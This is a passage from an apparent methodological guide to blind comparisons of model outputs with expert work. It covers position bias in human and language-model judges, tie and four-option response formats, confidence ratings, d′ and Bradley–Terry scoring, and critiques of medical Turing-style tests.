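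Liu and colleagues set the time limit to stop judges from searching for clues about the source. The limit also gives judges less time to find small errors, which could push the result towards an even split. Showing scattered slices involves a similar trade-off. The program's outlines sometimes had a recognisable look at the top and bottom of the target, which would have been obvious in a complete scan. Liu and colleagues say these features don't affect accuracy, but a judge who sees isolated slices can't check whether the outline runs smoothly from one slice to the next.

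The results of the two rounds were as follows:

| | First round | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that went to the program | 54.2% (p = 0.139) | 54% (p = 0.128) |
| Range across the nine oncologists | 45% to 65% | 44.5% to 68.5% |
| Slices on which at least five oncologists chose the program | 60.0% | 42.5% |

Liu and colleagues took their pass mark of 30 per cent from Turing. That is far too lenient for a preference question, where chance is 50 per cent. The near-even split is better evidence, and so are the results of an earlier stage, in which the same oncologists scored single outlines from the other ten patients, all in one colour. They found 97.4 per cent of the program's outlines and 98.3 per cent of the committee's clinically acceptable.

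In the repeat round, the program's overall share barely moved, but the number of slices on which it won a majority fell from 120 to 85, so the verdicts on individual slices were unstable. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report good consistency for eight of the nine oncologists, based on McNemar's test. This test checks whether a judge's changes of mind went equally often in each direction, so an oncologist who tossed a coin in both rounds would usually pass. Reporting how often each oncologist chose the same outline twice would have been more useful. The new colours also made it possible to check whether any oncologist favoured green or red, but the paper reports no such check.

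### What position bias does to a win rate

The order in which people compare two things can affect their judgement. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics (the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive), reported in 1860 that people who lifted two weights in turn made errors that depended on which they had lifted first. Psychologists call this the time-order error. One explanation is that the memory of the first weight shifts before the person lifts the second. An expert who reads two long reports in succession could have the same difficulty. Showing the items side by side puts less strain on memory, but a judge may still favour the one on the left or the one they read first.

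Suppose a judge knows nothing about the subject and picks the first item 60 per cent of the time. If the model's output comes first in 70 of 100 pairs, the judge is expected to choose it in 42 of those 70 (60 per cent) and in 12 of the other 30 (40 per cent). The model's expected total is therefore 54 wins, whatever the quality of its output. If its output comes first in 50 pairs, the expected total is 50 wins, with 30 from those pairs and 20 from the rest.

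Balancing the order removes the false advantage, but position bias still pulls the win rate towards 50 per cent. Suppose a different judge can see real differences and, without position bias, would choose the model's output 70 per cent of the time. On a fifth of the trials, this judge stops reading and takes the first item. (A judge who did that and guessed on the other trials would pick the first item 60 per cent of the time, as in the example above.) With balanced order, the model's output wins half of the trials where the judge stops reading, so its overall win rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 per cent, four points below the judge's real preference.

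Position can also give every judgement a small push. The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn paired choices into a strength score for each item, and *DIAL* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver for a version with order effects. In its simplest form, if *P* is the probability that the judge picks the first item,

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*<sub>first</sub> − *s*<sub>second</sub> + β

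where *s* is the strength of each item and β is the position bias. When the items are equally strong, a judge who picks the first one 60 per cent of the time has a β of about 0.41. The dilution depends on which kind of bias the judge has. The table shows what happens to a true preference of 70 per cent when the order is balanced:

| Share of first items chosen when the items are equal | Win rate if the judge sometimes ignores the content | Win rate if position nudges every choice |
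|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 75% | 60% | 66% |
| 90% | 54% | 58% |

A mild bias does little harm in a balanced test, but a strong one can hide a large difference. This matters most when the tester is hoping for an even split.

### Choosing how to set the order

A fixed order, with the model always first or always second, is the worst choice. The uninformed judge in the example would give the model 60 wins or 40, depending on its position, and either result would look like a real preference. Judges may also work out the pattern. Strict alternation balances the positions, but a judge who knows the pattern and recognises the model in one pair can identify it in all the others.

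Independent coin flips solve both problems on average, though not in every test. In 100 pairs, the model's output will usually come first between 40 and 60 times, which moves the uninformed judge's expected result by at most two wins. Large imbalances are more likely in small tests. With 20 pairs, a split of 14 to 6 or worse happens about one time in nine, and a 14-to-6 split gives the same percentages as the 70-to-30 example. Using fresh flips for each judge helps the imbalances cancel. The nine oncologists apparently all saw the same colours in each round, so adding more oncologists would not have evened out an imbalance, though any imbalance was probably small with 200 slices.

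Counterbalancing fixes in advance how many pairs show the model's output first. For 100 pairs, the tester writes "model first" on 50 slips and "model second" on 50, shuffles them, and deals one to each pair. The next judge gets the reverse of every assignment. Each judge then sees the model's output first in half the pairs, and with an even number of judges, each pair appears equally often in both orders. With an odd number, each pair appears once more in one order than in the other. Testers rarely have a good reason to flip a coin for each pair instead.

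A tester can also show each judge every pair in both orders. A judge who always picks the first item will then contradict themselves on every pair, which reveals the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends accepting a verdict only if it stays the same after the swap, and recording a tie otherwise. The resulting win rates aren't comparable with those from single judgements, because requiring two matching answers favours the stronger item. The judge who takes the first item on a fifth of the trials would choose the model 76 per cent of the time when it came first and 56 per cent when it came second, or 66 per cent overall. If the two choices are independent, the model would win about 80 per cent of the pairs that are not ties.

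A human judge's two choices on the same pair are unlikely to be independent. Someone who remembers the pair may repeat their answer to be consistent, which makes position bias look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by waiting two weeks and reshuffling, but judges may remember a striking case for longer. The method also doubles the work, which is hard to justify when a comparison takes over an hour, as it did in GDPval. Repeating a random subset of pairs in reverse order is a reasonable compromise.

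If each comparison is a separate call, a model judge doesn't remember earlier pairs, so testers can easily show it every pair in both orders. The verdict often changes with the order. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at cases where this happened with pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had chosen whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second, by 273 to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to even at 68 to 38. The direction can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight model judges on responses containing advertising, found that most leaned towards the second version and Llama-4-Maverick towards the first. Only GPT-5.4 had no clear lean in either of the two conditions. According to *Reward Modeling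 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as they often are in a Turing-style test. Order can affect even choices between short options. In *The Quine Test* (2026), Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman asked models to choose between pairs such as a rounded figure and an exact one, and Llama 3.1 8B changed its choice with the order 78 per cent of the time.

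### Checking for position bias and reporting it

In a balanced test, the first item should get about half of the decisive responses, whichever source is better. The simplest check is therefore a binomial test of the first item's share against 50 per cent, which gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if position had no effect. The test is weak in small samples. If judges choose the first item 60 times out of 100, the p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. At that sample size, the test would miss a true 60 per cent preference for the first item more than half the time. The share and its confidence interval, here roughly 50 to 70 per cent, are therefore much more informative than "no significant position bias" alone.

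The tester should also count how often each judge picks the first item. If one judge picks it 65 per cent of the time and another 35 per cent, the panel as a whole looks unbiased, but both judges' biases pull the result towards chance. Repeating a pair in the opposite order is a more direct check, because it shows whether a judge sticks with the same item or the same position.

The same check works with more than two items. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), model judges ranked five responses at a time, and the response in each position was ranked first between 17.9 and 22.4 per cent of the time. With randomised order and no position bias, each figure would be about 20 per cent. Reporting the figures shows readers that the effect was small, which saying only that the order was random would not.

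A published comparison of two items should report how positions were assigned, how many pairs put the model first, and the model's win rate in each position. The bias is half the gap between the two win rates. If the model wins 76 per cent of the time when it comes first and 56 per cent when it comes second, the balanced result is the average, 66 per cent, and position shifts the win rate by ten points in either direction. Averaging the two rates can also correct the result of a test that used an unbalanced order, provided the cases in each position were similar. For example, the uninformed judge who gave the model 54 wins out of 100 chose it 60 per cent of the time when it came first and 40 per cent when it came second, which averages to 50 per cent.

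## Two, three or four response options

In a strict two-way choice, a judge must pick one item even if both seem equally good or both seem wrong. Some testers therefore add a third option, such as "cannot tell" or "no preference". A few offer four options: first item, second item, both or neither. There is no settled convention. ASTM, a standards organisation, allows either a strict choice or a "no preference" option in its procedure for finding out which of two products people prefer.

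### What a strict choice conceals

*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM* (2025) describes a blind comparison between a chemistry model's answers and those of human experts. Evaluators had to choose one answer, and they preferred the human's in 57 per cent of cases. The paper takes this as a sign that the model can often match or beat an individual expert. But the evaluators could not answer "equal", so the model's 43 per cent may include both real preferences and arbitrary choices. Some evaluators may well have had no preference, since their separate ratings of creativity and reasoning quality did not differ significantly between the two sources.

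A strict choice also hides cases where the expert would reject both options. If two treatment plans would both harm the patient, the less harmful one still counts as a win for its source. *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes*, a study of dishes made with vitamin-enriched maize and sweet potato, points out that a taster may dislike both samples and still prefer one, so its tasters also rated every sample on a five-point scale of faces.

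Strict choice still has advantages. Every response counts, and judges can't skip the difficult pairs. It also picks up weak impressions, because a judge who feels unsure may still be right more often than not. It suits identification questions particularly well. When each pair has one real item and one machine output, "both" and "neither" can't be correct answers to "Which is the real one?", so the only extra option worth considering is "cannot tell". The case for more options is stronger for questions about preference or adequacy.

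### How people use a "no preference" option

Food scientists have studied the "no preference" option by asking people to compare two samples of the same product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave such pairs to more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were identical potato chips and there was a single "no preference" option, only about 30 per cent of people chose it, and the rest stated a preference. Moving the option elsewhere on the answer sheet made no significant difference, but offering two or three versions of it raised the share of people reporting no preference to as much as about 60 per cent. Korean consumers used the option less than Americans did.

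*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) found a similar result with chips, orange juice and cookies. Most people stated a preference between identical samples, even though they could have said they had none. Asking how much they liked each sample produced only slightly fewer false preferences.

People probably assume that they wouldn't be asked to compare two samples unless the samples differed. Experts may assume the same about two reports, though these experiments didn't test specialists judging work in their own field. Model judges also tend to find a difference. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) altered answers to questions about images in ways that should not affect their quality, such as paraphrasing. When four models compared the original and altered answers under the simplest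 instructions, they called them equal in only 13 to 18 per cent of cases. When the same models scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 43 to 50 per cent.

A tie option therefore removes some false preferences but leaves many in place. It is also ambiguous, because a judge may choose it when both items are excellent or when both are useless. According to Quirk's, a trade magazine, market researchers often then split the ties between the two products or drop them. After that, nobody can tell which kind of tie a judge meant.

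"Cannot tell" is ambiguous in another way, since it can mean that the items look equal or that the judge lacks the information to compare them. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge images, offers a way to separate these meanings. Its human raters compare the outputs of computer-vision methods and may answer "cannot tell". Where a reference image exists, the raters then see it on a second screen and answer again. A rater who first answers "cannot tell" and then makes a firm choice evidently lacked information. A medical test could do the same by showing judges a laboratory result that arrived after the original decision.

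### Confidence ratings in the Finnish Turing test

A tester can also keep the strict choice and ask how sure the judge is. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, did this in a live Turing test in Finnish. Each of 36 judges typed questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and saw both answers together. After every round, the judge had to say which answer came from the person and rate their confidence from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("completely certain"). Each judge gave a final verdict after at least three rounds.

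The results include a category called "undecided", but the judges never had that option. Segersven and Henttonen created it afterwards by recoding every choice with a confidence of 1, which is established practice in this kind of research. They then calculated an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right and 0 if correct and incorrect answers are equally common. It is negative if judges are wrong more often than right. The counts were as follows:

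| | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rounds (178) | 66 | 70 | 42 (24%) | −0.02 |
| Final verdicts (36) | 17 | 16 | 3 (8%) | 0.03 |

The judges performed at about chance level on both measures. They became more confident as the conversation went on, but not noticeably more accurate. A test with an "undecided" button in place of the confidence scale might have shown less of this pattern, because only some judges would have pressed the button in the early rounds.

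A confidence rating also preserves the judge's choice, so the tester can check whether hesitant judges were right more than half the time. If they were, they could partly detect a difference between the items. Recoding hesitant choices as undecided loses this information. Undecided answers also pull the ratio towards zero. For example, 60 correct, 20 incorrect and 20 undecided answers give a ratio of 0.40, but without the undecided ones it would be 0.50. A tester who recodes hesitant choices should report the result both ways.

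### A four-option test of qualitative coding

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) used a four-option design to compare people with language models at qualitative coding. Three trained people and five models independently coded 2,560 messages from teachers using an AI platform for help with their work. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several codes or none.

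One expert, whom the paper calls the verifier, then judged 855 pairs of code sets. The verifier had a doctorate in education, had taught in schools, and had not taken part in the coding. Each pair contained two sets of codes for the same message, shown in random order with their sources hidden. The verifier could answer "Set 1 preferred", "Set 2 preferred", "Both adequate" or "Neither adequate".

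| Response | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One set preferred | 801 | 93.7% |
| Both adequate | 27 | 3.2% |
| Neither adequate | 27 | 3.2% |

These figures cover every pair in the study, but only 555 pairs compared a person's codes with a model's. Another 210 compared two models, 85 compared two people, and five were included to cover rare codes. The verifier chose one set of codes over the other in 515 of the 555 human-model pairs, preferring the human codes in 265 (51.5 per cent) and the model's in 250 (48.5 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the human share is 47.0 to 55.9 per cent. The paper doesn't report how the other 40 pairs divided between "both" and "neither".

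The first set received 47.8 per cent of the decisive choices and the second 52.2 per cent, which is compatible with no position bias.

The near-even total conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Decisive comparisons with human coders | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 102 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 102 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 106 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 103 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 102 | 37.3% |

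Each model had about 100 comparisons, so the individual figures are imprecise, and neither of the top two is significantly above 50 per cent. But the five figures differ more than chance would easily produce (p ≈ 0.003 on a chi-squared test of these counts). The overall 48.5 per cent therefore depends on which models were included, and would have been about 55 per cent without the two weakest.

The spread in the five models' win rates also helps to answer the objection that an inattentive judge would produce an even split too, because a verifier clicking at random would have given all five about the same rate. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues instead take the comparisons between human coders as confirmation that the verifier could discriminate meaningfully. The three coders won 53.6, 48.2 and 48.1 per cent of their decisive comparisons. These figures can't confirm this, because random clicking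 would also produce a nearly even split.

The models had looked much worse than the people on a match score, which measures the overlap between two coders' sets for a message and equals 1 when the sets are identical. The average was 0.52 when both coders were human and 0.30 when one was a model. The verifier's choices suggest that much of this gap reflects a difference in interpretation. When only one set in a pair contained the code "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the verifier endorsed it 65 per cent of the time if a model had applied it and 23 per cent if a person had. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adjusting support to students' levels, the figures were 27 per cent for models and 86 per cent for people. These percentages are rough because the typical code had only 18 such pairs.

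Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues acknowledge that all of this rests on one person's judgement. A second verifier might have sided with the human coders more often, or answered "both" in a quarter of the pairs. The single verifier's habits also determine how useful the extra options were. This verifier chose them in only 54 of 855 responses, probably in part because of the wording.

### Why "preferred" and "fits" give different information

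The four options in the coding study overlap. A verifier who thinks both sets are adequate but prefers the first could honestly choose either "Set 1 preferred" or "Both adequate". A verifier who thinks both are inadequate but the first is less bad could honestly choose either "Set 1 preferred" or "Neither adequate". The 801 decisive answers therefore don't show whether even the preferred set was adequate. In principle, both sets could have been inadequate in as few as 27 pairs or as many as 828.

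In *Clinical acceptability of automatically generated lymph node levels* (Maroongroge, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024), five radiation oncologists compared a model's outlines of lymph-node regions in the neck with outlines that they or their colleagues had drawn more than six months earlier. They could prefer one outline or answer "either" or "neither", and they did not know which outline was the model's. Each oncologist scored seven regions in each of 15 patients, for a total of 525 scores.

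| Response | Scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model's outline | 247 | 47% |
| Manual outline | 88 | 17% |
| Either | 189 | 36% |
| Neither | 1 | 0.2% |

Maroongroge and colleagues emphasise that the model's outline was as good or better in 83 per cent of scores, which counts every "either" in its favour. Counted the same way, the manual outline was as good or better in 53 per cent. The model's win rate, excluding ties, was 74 per cent. All three figures are correct, but readers need the four counts to see how they fit together.

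The "either" option was useful here. The oncologists chose it in 60 per cent of scores for the region under the chin, but in only 19 per cent for the region at the back of the neck. If they had been forced to pick one, more than half of their answers about the region under the chin would not have reflected a preference.

In a second blinded study, the oncologists rated each outline separately on a five-point scale. They judged that 92 per cent of the model's outlines and 82 per cent of the manual ones needed no edits. The model's outlines were therefore also more often adequate, but the difference was much smaller than the model's win rate suggests.

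The separate ratings also show why a single "neither" doesn't mean that both outlines needed edits in only one comparison. If 8 per cent of the model's outlines and 18 per cent of the manual ones needed edits, independently of each other, both would have needed edits in about eight of the 525 comparisons. Apparently the oncologists either reserved "neither" for worse problems or picked the outline that needed less work.

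The model may also have had an advantage with this panel. The team first trained a preliminary model on the five oncologists' outlines of the 15 test patients. That model drafted outlines for 32 other patients, a resident corrected them, and the team trained the final model on the corrected outlines. The final model had therefore learned indirectly from the judges' work, and its outlines may have resembled their shared style. Maroongroge and colleagues warn that this process could inflate their overlap scores. It could also affect the oncologists' preferences.

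### Scoring a four-option test

The overlap disappears if the options describe whether each item fits the case: "only A fits", "only B fits", "both fit" and "neither fits". Whatever the judge thinks of the two items, exactly one of these is true. The tester decodes A and B into model and reference, then calculates:

- model's acceptability = (model only + both) / all pairs
- reference's acceptability = (reference only + both) / all pairs
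- win rate = model only / (model only + reference only)

Suppose a panel judges 200 pairs. It finds only the model's output acceptable in 70, only the reference acceptable in 60, both acceptable in 40 and neither acceptable in 30. The model's output is therefore acceptable in 110 pairs (55 per cent) and the reference in 100 (50 per cent). The model's win rate, which counts only the 130 pairs with exactly one acceptable option, is 70 out of 130, or 53.8 per cent.

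The first column below shows this test. Judges reject nearly everything in the second test and accept nearly everything in the third. The last two rows show the results the simpler formats would give if judges chose the item that fit, called a tie when both or neither fit, and split evenly when they had to guess.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's item fits | 70 | 7 | 7 |
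| Only the reference fits | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Both fit | 40 | 4 | 183 |
| Neither fits | 30 | 183 | 4 |
| Model's acceptability | 55% | 5.5% | 95% |
| Reference's acceptability | 50% | 5% | 94.5% |
| Win rate | 53.8% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Ties, with three options | 70 | 187 | 187 |
| Model's share, with a strict choice | 52.5% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

All three tests have the same win rate. In the second, the judges rejected both items in 91.5 per cent of pairs, so nobody should use the model, and the reference is no better. In the third, the model is nearly always acceptable. A two-option or three-option test would give identical results for the second and third. A published win rate from a four-option test is therefore almost meaningless without the number of "both" and "neither" responses.

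When both items fit, the "fits" wording doesn't record which one the judge prefers, so the third test could have missed a strong preference for the reference in 183 of its 200 pairs. The tester can also ask "Which is better?" after the judge has said which items fit. This takes longer, but it gives both the acceptability figures and a preference for every pair.

The judges also need a definition of "fits". One radiologist might take it to mean "contains no dangerous error", and another "I would sign this". The definition usually works best when it describes an action, such as "I would use this for the patient without changing it". Including a few items with known faults also helps, because they can expose a judge who accepts nearly everything, as the medical student's prescriptions could in the MYCIN evaluation.

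### When judges reject the reference

In the first test above, the judges rejected the reference in half of the pairs, counting the 70 in which only the model's item fitted and the 30 in which neither did. A high rejection rate casts doubt on the judges' opinion of the model's output too if the reference is an established fact, such as a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. If the reference is an expert's work, a high rate means that beating it is only a modest achievement.

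In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) ran into this problem with a published dataset of messages in which people describe their problems to a therapist. Earlier researchers had labelled each message with the cognitive distortions it showed, meaning biased patterns of thinking such as assuming that other people think badly of you. The team had GPT-4 label the same messages five times and kept the labels that came up repeatedly.

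Three experts then judged 101 messages, each with the human and the model labels in random order. Two were practising clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the paper, and the third was a psychology researcher. They had six options: either label, both, none, or partial agreement with either one. Counting partial agreement, all three split about evenly between the human and the model labels. They differed greatly in how often they rejected both:

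| Expert | Chose "None" |
|---|---|
| First | 5% |
| Second | 9% |
| Third | 45% |

A strict choice would have hidden the third expert's view that nearly half of the pairs contained no correct label, a criticism of the published labels as much as of GPT-4's. All three experts would have appeared to agree that the two sources were equally good.

It isn't clear who was right. The first two experts agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.44) and barely with the third (0.16 and 0.11), so the third may have had a stricter standard. But the team found that many messages describe events and feelings without stating any thoughts. A therapist would normally ask more questions before naming a distortion, and the third expert may have chosen "None" when a message didn't contain enough information to judge. A separate option for "not enough information" would have distinguished between these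 two explanations.

The 45 per cent can't be applied to the whole dataset either. The team chose only messages on which the human and model labels had nothing in common, took every eligible message with a rare label, and limited the common labels to ten messages each. The original labels were probably less reliable for these messages than for the rest. Even across the whole dataset, though, the two people who first labelled it agreed only about a third of the time.

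### The costs of letting judges opt out

Judges may use "both" or "neither" to avoid a hard decision. *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option*, a paper on shopping, offers two explanations for why people decline to choose. Either none of the alternatives appeals to them, or choosing would mean a difficult trade-off, such as price against quality. An expert comparing a thorough report that has one error with a brief report that has none faces a similar trade-off, and answering "both fit" is easier than deciding how much the error matters.

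There is some evidence that letting people opt out improves the choices they do make. In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2020), people chose between real goods. Those who could put off the decision at a small cost generally made more consistent choices than those who had to choose, presumably because they deferred when they would otherwise have picked arbitrarily. An expert test can similarly make opting out take a little effort by requiring a one-line reason for "both" and "neither". This discourages evasion and shows whether "neither" meant a wrong answer or missing information. The effort has to stay small, or judges will go back to inventing preferences.

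Differences between judges' thresholds are a harder problem, as the responses of the three psychology experts show. If one judge answers "neither" in 5 per cent of pairs and another in 45 per cent, both are far from the panel's average of 25 per cent. The more lenient judge also gives more decisive responses and so influences the win rate more. Reporting the four counts for each judge makes these differences visible. They should narrow if the judges discuss a few practice cases beforehand and agree on examples of a barely acceptable item.

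The number of options matters too. Jeon and colleagues found that people were about twice as likely to report no preference when they had more ways to say so. Those options all meant the same thing, whereas "both" and "neither" have different meanings, but judges given these two options may still opt out more often than judges given a single tie option. The tie rate in a four-option test is therefore not comparable with that in a three-option test. Each opt-out also leaves one fewer decisive response, so a test that relies on the win rate needs more pairs.

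Food scientists deal with differing thresholds by including identical pairs. In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) used them to find people who avoid the "no preference" option, so that they could exclude those people's answers. The share of people who state a preference between identical samples can also serve as a baseline for the whole panel. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call this share the "identicality norm". It can vary with the type of product, so a figure for potato chips can't be used for radiology reports. They also show that an earlier test based on this norm gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

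Experts would easily spot exact copies shown side by side. Two drafts by the same model or two outlines by the same doctor would work better, though they may differ slightly in quality. If a judge hardly ever answers "both" or "neither" on such pairs, their decisive answers on other pairs deserve less trust. Excluding that judge is risky with a panel of five or six, and a tester who decides on exclusions after seeing the results can easily remove the people who disliked the model. It is safer to set the rule in advance and report the results with and without the excluded judges.

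### Four response options and four items

A test that offers four responses about two items is easy to confuse with one in which the judge picks from four items, but their chance levels differ. *Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Automated Detection of Primary Spine Tumors on MRI* (Ouyang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of overlooking this difference. Each question in its test contained four copies of the same scan, each with a box drawn around the tumour. A doctor had drawn one of the boxes, and three versions of a detection model had drawn the others. Six doctors had to say which box a human had drawn, in 100 questions on cross-sectional views and 100 on side views. The images appeared in random order.

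A doctor who guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. The results were as follows:

| | Cross-sectional view | Side view | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, average of six doctors | 51.2% | 44.5% | 75% |
| Wrong, least accurate doctor | 62% | 59% | 75% |
| Right, average of six doctors | 48.8% | 55.5% | 25% |

The doctors found the human's box about twice as often as they would have by guessing. Even the least accurate doctor was right 38 times out of 100, a score that fewer than one in 200 people would reach by guessing. Ouyang and colleagues still concluded that the doctors could not tell the boxes apart and that the system had passed. To pass, the system needed every doctor to be wrong more than 30 per cent of the time, the same threshold as in the cervical cancer study. A doctor who found the human's box in 69 questions out of 100 would therefore have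 counted as fooled. This threshold is even more lenient with four items than with two, because guessers find the human's box less often.

The layout may have helped the doctors. The three model versions shared a design and differed mainly in the number of layers, so their boxes probably resembled one another. A doctor could then have looked for the odd one out without knowing anything about how people draw boxes. The result therefore doesn't show how easily doctors could tell a single model box from a human one. Showing two human boxes and two model boxes would have removed this clue but would have required a different scoring rule.

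The detection system may still be good at finding tumours, since a box can be accurate even when judges recognise it as the system's. But the test gave no evidence that its boxes pass for a doctor's. For an identification question, the chance level depends on how many items the judge chooses from and how many of them are correct. If a two-item test adds "cannot tell" as a third response, a judge who guesses between the items is still right in half of the answers that pick one.

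## How many judgements are needed and how to analyse them

Most of the analysis compares a count with the count expected by chance. In *Clinical Validation and Treatment Plan Evaluation Based on Autodelineation*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) had two oncologists compare a program's outlines for prostate radiotherapy with approved manual ones. Both saw the same 112 slices, with the outlines in random colours, and chose the outline that was better for clinical use. The first chose the program's outline 59 times, a win rate of 59/112, or 52.7 per cent, and the second chose it 60 times.

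The exact binomial test treats each choice as a fair coin toss, so the probability of exactly *k* wins in *n* choices is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *n*, divided by 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding up these probabilities for 59 or more wins and for 53 or fewer gives p = 0.64, so the first oncologist's choices are compatible with having no preference. The same test can also reveal position bias.

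These results are also compatible with a range of other win rates, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 62 per cent. With *n* judgements and a win rate near one half, the interval extends roughly 100/√*n* percentage points to either side, which is 10 points for 100 judgements and 5 points for 400. Halving the interval's width therefore takes four times as many judgements.

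### Measuring sensitivity

On an identification question, the same calculations apply to the proportion of correct answers. Testers often convert this proportion to d′ (sensitivity), which measures how well a judge tells two sources apart. The idea is that each item gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary from item to item, and d′ is the distance between the averages for the two sources, in standard deviations. A judge who sees one item from each source and names the more machine-like one has

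d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The √2 appears because the judge compares two varying impressions instead of one.

| Correct in a two-item test | d′ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 75% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 1.19 |

Converting accuracy to d′ makes results from different formats comparable. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right 76 per cent of the time with pairs and 69 per cent with single items, so part of the higher accuracy with pairs is purely statistical.

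If a judge favours one position, the tester should calculate *z* separately for each order. Suppose a judge says "first" in 76 per cent of trials where the machine's item is first, and in 44 per cent of trials where it is second. Dividing the difference between the two *z* values by √2 gives a d′ of 0.61. Calculating d′ from the judge's overall accuracy of 66 per cent would give 0.58, which is slightly too low.

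Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, used this kind of analysis in experiments with more than 3,800 human judges. The judges read a short story about deception, irony or a misunderstanding, followed by two answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model. In some trials they were asked to identify the human's answer, and in others the AI's. With GPT-5's answers, d′ was 0.77 (95 per cent interval 0.54 to 0.99) when judges looked for the AI's answer, but only 0.27 (0.07 to 0.48) when they looked for the human's. By the formula above, these values correspond to about 71 and 58 per cent correct.

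Neither interval includes zero, so the judges did better than chance on both questions. The gap between the questions is surprising, because naming one answer in a pair also identifies the other. A tester should therefore choose one wording in advance and avoid comparing the result with a study that used the opposite wording.

### Paired answers, several sources and ties

With the "fits" wording, the four responses form a paired table:

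| | Reference fits | Reference does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model's item fits | Both | Only the model's |
| Model's item does not fit | Only the reference | Neither |

McNemar's test compares the two decisive counts, the number of "only the model's" responses (*b*) and the number of "only the reference" responses (*c*). The tester compares the statistic (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With small counts, the exact binomial test on *b* out of *b* + *c* is better. An ordinary chi-squared test of the two acceptability rates would be wrong because it assumes that the rates come from separate sets of cases.

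In the earlier 200-pair example, the 70 and 60 decisive responses give p = 0.43 on the exact test. The test excludes "both" and "neither" responses, but they still count in the estimated difference in acceptability, which is (*b* − *c*) divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −6 to 16.

When a test includes several sources, such as three models and a doctor, the Bradley–Terry model can combine all the comparisons to give each source one strength score, *s*. Without position bias, the formula given earlier needs only the two scores. Only differences between scores matter, so the tester can set the reference's score to zero. If model A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with the reference and model B wins 45 per cent, their scores are 0.41 and −0.20. The formula then predicts that A would beat B about 65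 per cent of the time, even if no judge compared them. Some direct comparisons between A and B are worth including as a check, because the prediction can fail if, say, judges notice layout in one pairing and accuracy in another.

This basic model has no place for ties. With π standing for e<sup>*s*</sup>, it gives source *i* a probability of π<sub>*i*</sub> / (π<sub>*i*</sub> + π<sub>*j*</sub>) of beating source *j*. Davidson's extension adds a parameter ν (nu) for how readily judges call ties:

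P(*i* beats *j*) = π<sub>*i*</sub> / (π<sub>*i*</sub> + π<sub>*j*</sub> + ν√(π<sub>*i*</sub>π<sub>*j*</sub>))

and the probability of a tie has the same denominator, with ν√(π<sub>*i*</sub>π<sub>*j*</sub>) on top. The Rao–Kupper extension instead assumes that judges call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold:

P(*i* beats *j*) = π<sub>*i*</sub> / (π<sub>*i*</sub> + θπ<sub>*j*</sub>)

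A θ (theta) of 1 means no ties, and higher values mean more ties. When two sources are equally strong, judges declare a tie a third of the time if ν is 1 or θ is 2. Both extensions predict fewer ties as the gap in strength grows, and the choice between them rarely matters much in practice.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Shen and colleagues found no significant difference for either oncologist (P > .05), and they take this to mean that their model "performed equally well or even better than human delineation". But the first oncologist's interval of 43 to 62 per cent is consistent with a clear preference for either the manual outlines or the program's.

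This reasoning also gives testers an incentive to collect less data. With only 20 judgements, the result for a model whose true win rate is 30 per cent would be non-significant more than half the time. Liu and colleagues made the same inference in the cervical cancer study, but with far more judgements to support it.

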